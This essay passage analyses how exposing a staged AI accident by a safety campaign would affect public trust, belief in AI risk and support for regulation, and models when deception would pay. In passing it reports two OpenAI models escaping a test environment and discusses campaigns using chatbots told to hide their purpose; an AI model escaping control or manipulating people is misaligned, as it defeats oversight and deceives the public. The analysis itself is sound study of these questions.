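Whether distrust spreads depends on whom people group with the culprit. Bless and Schwarz found that thinking about a scandal lowered trust in politicians as a class but tended to raise ratings of individual politicians who were not involved. After the staged accident, trust in "AI safety groups" would probably fall, but an independent scientist with a public record of disagreeing with the group might lose no trust or even gain some.

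Several things would make people more likely to judge the whole field by one group's deception. Most Americans probably could not name an AI safety organisation, so they would have no honest example to compare with the dishonest one. The groups also share funders, staff, meeting places and sometimes publicists. An outsider who learns that one publicity firm represents many of them may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that they plan their messages together.

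Opponents already describe them this way. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares the field to what it calls the censorship industry. It connects METR, which tests AI models, with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its funding from the US government. The article appeared three days before the allegation about Coxon's publicist, so the allegation cannot have caused it. But the article shows that critics already had an explanation that would make one group's deception look like everybody's.

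The vaccine ruse in Pakistan is the most worrying precedent, because parents turned down vaccines from a programme that had no part in the deception. They could not tell an honest vaccinator from a spy, and guessing wrong seemed dangerous. Both conditions are weaker for AI safety groups, because a journalist can compare two groups' evidence and a voter would not expect misplaced trust in one to harm her child. Distrust would probably spread less between AI safety groups than it did between vaccination programmes in Pakistan, but more than it did in Jamison and colleagues' study, where students had little reason to link one economist with another.

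Allies could limit the damage to themselves by quickly condemning the deception and publishing their own evidence. That would probably make things worse for the exposed group, since Kreps and Kriner found that criticism hurt most when it came from an unexpected source. An ally that had already shared the staged video would find it harder to distance itself from the group, even if it had believed the video was real.

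### Belief in the danger

A faked accident is not evidence that AI is safe, so someone who thought a catastrophe 20 per cent likely, and raised this to 30 after seeing the video, should return to 20 on learning that it was staged. She might go lower if she reasoned that people with real evidence would not have needed to invent any. Costello and colleagues saw belief fall below its starting level after they exposed their misleading chatbot, but they had also rebutted its claims in detail, as opponents of an AI safety campaign would be keen to do.

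The closest real case is the leaked climate emails. As with AI, scientists were warning of a danger that most people could not assess for themselves, and organised opponents wanted to discredit the warning. Only about 13 per cent of Americans said the emails had lowered their trust in climate scientists, and trust soon stabilised. The damage could be greater in this example because the group would be guilty, whereas inquiries cleared the climate scientists. But it could also be smaller, because the accusation would be against campaigners rather than leading researchers in the field. I expect the average fall in belief to be modest and partly temporary, with a larger fall among people who already disliked the proposed regulation.

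The effect would depend largely on why people believe in the danger. Lichtenberg applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of the availability cascade to Coxon's warning. In a cascade, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, even without new evidence, and a true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one. If many Americans worry about AI mainly because everybody else seems to, news that campaigners had manufactured some of the alarm could make them doubt that the agreement is real. Belief might then fall by more than the discrediting of one video would justify.

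People independent of any campaign have also warned of the danger. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Exposing a staged accident would not discredit the letter or the reported escape, but it might lead people to ask whether the next real incident was staged too. That doubt would do serious harm if the incident called for a quick response.

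### Support for the policy

The safety-testing law would probably survive the exposure if it had already passed. In Loewenstein and colleagues' study, most participants kept their treatment choices after learning that a form had steered them. In Xiang and Neo's, the Chinese government kept more than half the support it had gained from flattering figures. Neither result transfers very well, because a treatment preference is personal and respondents in China may have hidden their disapproval. But repealing a law also takes votes and time, so a law is somewhat harder to reverse than an opinion.

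A bill still awaiting a vote would be more vulnerable. Maxey found that exposing either spin or deceit reduced support for a president's policy, and exposure would also give legislators with doubts about the bill a respectable reason to oppose it. Survey experiments probably exaggerate the penalty, since corruption had a large effect on votes in survey experiments but almost none in field experiments.

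Support for the law would be more likely to survive the campaign's exposure if people had other reasons to want it. Ortutay and Sanders report that most Americans want the government to protect workers and limit environmental harm, as well as keep AI under human control. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71 per cent opposed a data centre in their area. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised test with 3,467 British adults, in which reading about human extinction made people less willing to act than reading about any of the other AI harms. Finding out that a video about a rogue machine was fake would do little to weaken the case for regulating AI to protect jobs, but it would do more damage to the case for a law that only makes sense if machines can escape human control.

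### Loyalty, opponents and persuasive machines

Partisan loyalty protected President Bush, because most Republicans did not believe his administration had deliberately misled them about Iraq. An AI safety campaign would have less of this protection. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Bipartisan support helps a campaign pass laws, but it leaves neither party with a strong reason to defend the campaign after a scandal.

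Exposure could make the issue partisan. Within a day of the allegation about Coxon, the conservative site RedState ran *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), which treated it as proven. Among Americans who followed the climate emails story, conservatives were far more likely than liberals to say they had lost trust. If opinion on AI split the same way, a campaign could keep most of its national support and still lose the votes it needed from one party.

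A visible danger would reduce the loss of trust. The accurate warning that Russia would invade Ukraine may have restored some faith in British and American intelligence, because anyone could see the invasion happen. A serious and well-documented AI accident could do the same for AI safety researchers.

Organised opponents would deepen the loss of trust. Vaccination in Pakistan fell most where Islamist parties were strong and stayed stable where they had little support. The AI industry's allies are not comparable to the Taliban, but if the story of manipulation were true, they could use it without inventing anything. They have money, sympathetic news sites and, according to Model Republic, access to a network of influencers who can spread a damaging story within hours.

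A campaign that used a persuasive AI to mislead people would be in a particularly weak position. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people judged a campaign's methods less acceptable when they knew its chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose. The DISARM experiment found that exposing one manipulative chatbot lowered trust in AI assistants generally. A group that warns about manipulative machines would also look hypocritical if it had deployed one, and von Sikorski's review of scandals found that hypocrisy increased the damage. If the chatbot's written instructions leaked, they could prove an intent to deceive that a human campaigner might have denied.

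### When manipulation would pay

A campaign that cared only about winning could weigh these losses against what deception might gain. In an invented example, an honest campaign has a 30 per cent chance of getting its law passed. Manipulation raises the chance to 45 per cent if nobody finds out, but exposure before the vote cuts it to 10 per cent. If *p* is the chance of exposure, manipulation does better when:

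0.45(1 − *p*) + 0.10*p* > 0.30

0.45 − 0.35*p* > 0.30

*p* < 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43

So manipulation wins more often only if the chance of exposure is below about 43 per cent. Now suppose that exposure also harms later campaigns, and that the harm is equivalent to losing 0.4 of a success:

0.45(1 − *p*) + (0.10 − 0.40)*p* > 0.30

0.45 − 0.75*p* > 0.30

*p* < 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20

The threshold falls to 20 per cent. It is also sensitive to how well manipulation works when it stays secret, as the next table shows. The other numbers are unchanged.

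| Success if manipulation stays secret | Threshold, this campaign only | Threshold, counting later campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 33% | 14% |
| 45% | 43% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The top row may be the most realistic for a campaign whose honest case is already persuasive. In Batteux and colleagues' study, a government representative gained no trust by expressing false certainty. Also, 73 per cent of Americans are already concerned about human survival, which leaves fewer people for a staged accident to convince. One of the lower rows might better fit a campaign on a subject that the public ignores.

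Campaigners are likely to underestimate *p*. If ten people know about the staged accident and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that it comes out is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With five people it is 23 per cent, which is above the threshold calculated with later campaigns included. These figures leave out hostile journalists, who would be looking for such a story.

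Two complications favour manipulation. Opponents may also accuse honest campaigns of manipulation, and Cohen and colleagues found that even refuted accusations leave some suspicion. If false accusations cut the honest campaign's average chance of success from 30 to 27 per cent, the thresholds rise to 51 and 24 per cent. Exposure may also come only after the law has passed. If the law then survives, exposure harms only later campaigns, and the threshold is 0.15 / 0.40, or about 38 per cent.

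Other groups would bear much of that later loss. In the original example, a group that considers only its own law would accept a 30 per cent risk of exposure, because its break-even risk is 43 per cent. The AI safety movement as a whole would lose at that level of risk, since its break-even point is only 20 per cent. Allied groups therefore have good reason to object to a deception even when they share its aim and expect it to work.
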